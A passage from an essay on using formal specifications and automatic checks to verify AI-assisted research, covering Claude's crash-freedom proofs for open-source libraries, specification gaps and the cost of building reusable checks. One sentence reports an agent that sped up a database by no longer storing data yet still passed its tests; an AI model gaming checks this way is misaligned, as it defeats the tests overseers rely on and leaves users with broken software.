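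A direct test would take two copies of a model and give only one extra training on checkable tasks. Experts would then compare the copies' research plans without knowing which copy wrote each plan. The test would need about 200 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a 60% preference for one copy. At half an hour each, the comparisons would take 100 hours of expert time.

### Specifications that a proof checker can enforce

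A formal specification states exactly what a program must do, and a proof can establish that the program does it for every permitted input without testing each one. An eight-byte input has about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ possible values, and testing them all at a million per second would take more than 500,000 years.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with Theorem, a software verification company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The work started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), software converted these tests into formal specifications, and Claude then wrote about 180 million lines of proof. In the process, Claude found hundreds of bugs that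 fuzz testing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test passes data into a library. They show that the test program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, for every input under 64 megabytes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the guarantee applies to a model of one type of processor, RISC-V, running Linux.

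A program can satisfy that specification and still be useless. For example, a decompression program that returned an empty file for every input would never crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with errors like this, where software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should behave. These errors rarely cause the failures that automatic tools detect.

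One specification for compression software is that compressing and then decompressing any data returns the original. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes lean-zip, a project that proves this property. But a program that copied its input without compressing it would also meet this specification, so somebody has to decide how small the output should be and how long the program may take. Lorica also describes an agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and still passed the tests.

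The proof also assumes that everything the program runs on works correctly. kirancodes tested a verified implementation of the compression format zlib and found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software the program runs on (*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*). Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to choosing specifications, models and assumptions.

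Sometimes people made these choices long ago. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib conforms to the format's published standard. Machine learning research has similar cases, such as a compute kernel that must implement the same function as a reference program. A proof could cover inputs that tests miss, though its author would still have to specify how much rounding error is acceptable. Most claims about training have no such specification, because whether an architecture will learn better from a large collection of text depends on the text as well as the code.

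### Does this only move the judgment?

One objection is that all these methods still need an expert, who now writes the check instead of grading the work. The August study partly supports this. Its agents still needed benchmarks that people had chosen or built, although they could do without human suggestions for methods. The 30 runs that started from an experienced researcher's idea did no better than the 30 that didn't. Wen, Qiu and colleagues also expect the bottleneck in this kind of research to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations.

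The usual reply is that one check can serve many attempts. Suppose a check takes $c$ hours to build, grading an attempt by hand takes $g$ hours, and auditing an attempt that has been through the check takes $a$ hours on average. Building the check saves expert time once the number of attempts exceeds

$$n = \frac{c}{g-a}$$

The maintainers who wrote the FrontierCode tasks spent more than 40 hours on each. If grading a patch by hand takes 30 minutes and auditing an automatic grade takes 6, the check saves 24 minutes per attempt, so it takes 100 attempts to recover 40 hours of work. Building the check can therefore save time for an overnight loop, which can easily make that many attempts, but not for a researcher who submits three patches.

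A specification can also be far shorter than the work it checks. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, acknowledges that automated proof moves the difficulty to defining the specification, but he expects that to be much quicker than writing the proof by hand. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, can be stated in one line, which says that no positive integers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ for any integer $n$ above 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude's computer-checked proof runs to 13 million lines.

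Sometimes people can define a check once for a whole class of tasks. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a generator that produces specifications for translating code from the proof language Rocq to another, Lean. Human oversight stays constant as the number of translations grows, and Theorem reports that the work went 350 times faster than manual verification. Translation suits this method because the original code determines what the new code must do.

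Without such a reference, a check that works for many tasks usually tests less of what each task is meant to achieve. All 123 libraries can be checked for crashes, but that doesn't show whether any of them does what it is supposed to do. Checking that the original data is returned tests more of what a compression program is for, but can't be used for most other software. Reusing a check also spreads its mistakes. An expert who misjudges one experiment affects only one verdict, while a faulty benchmark could have misdirected all of the roughly 160 attempts to fix a given behavior in the August study.

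The reply is therefore strong for questions that many attempts can address, such as how to make a model less deceptive, but much weaker for a decision a laboratory makes once, such as whether to spend the next three years on interpretability or on new architectures. A rubric for that decision would apply to only a handful of proposals, and the laboratory would have to settle most of what it was trying to decide in order to write it.
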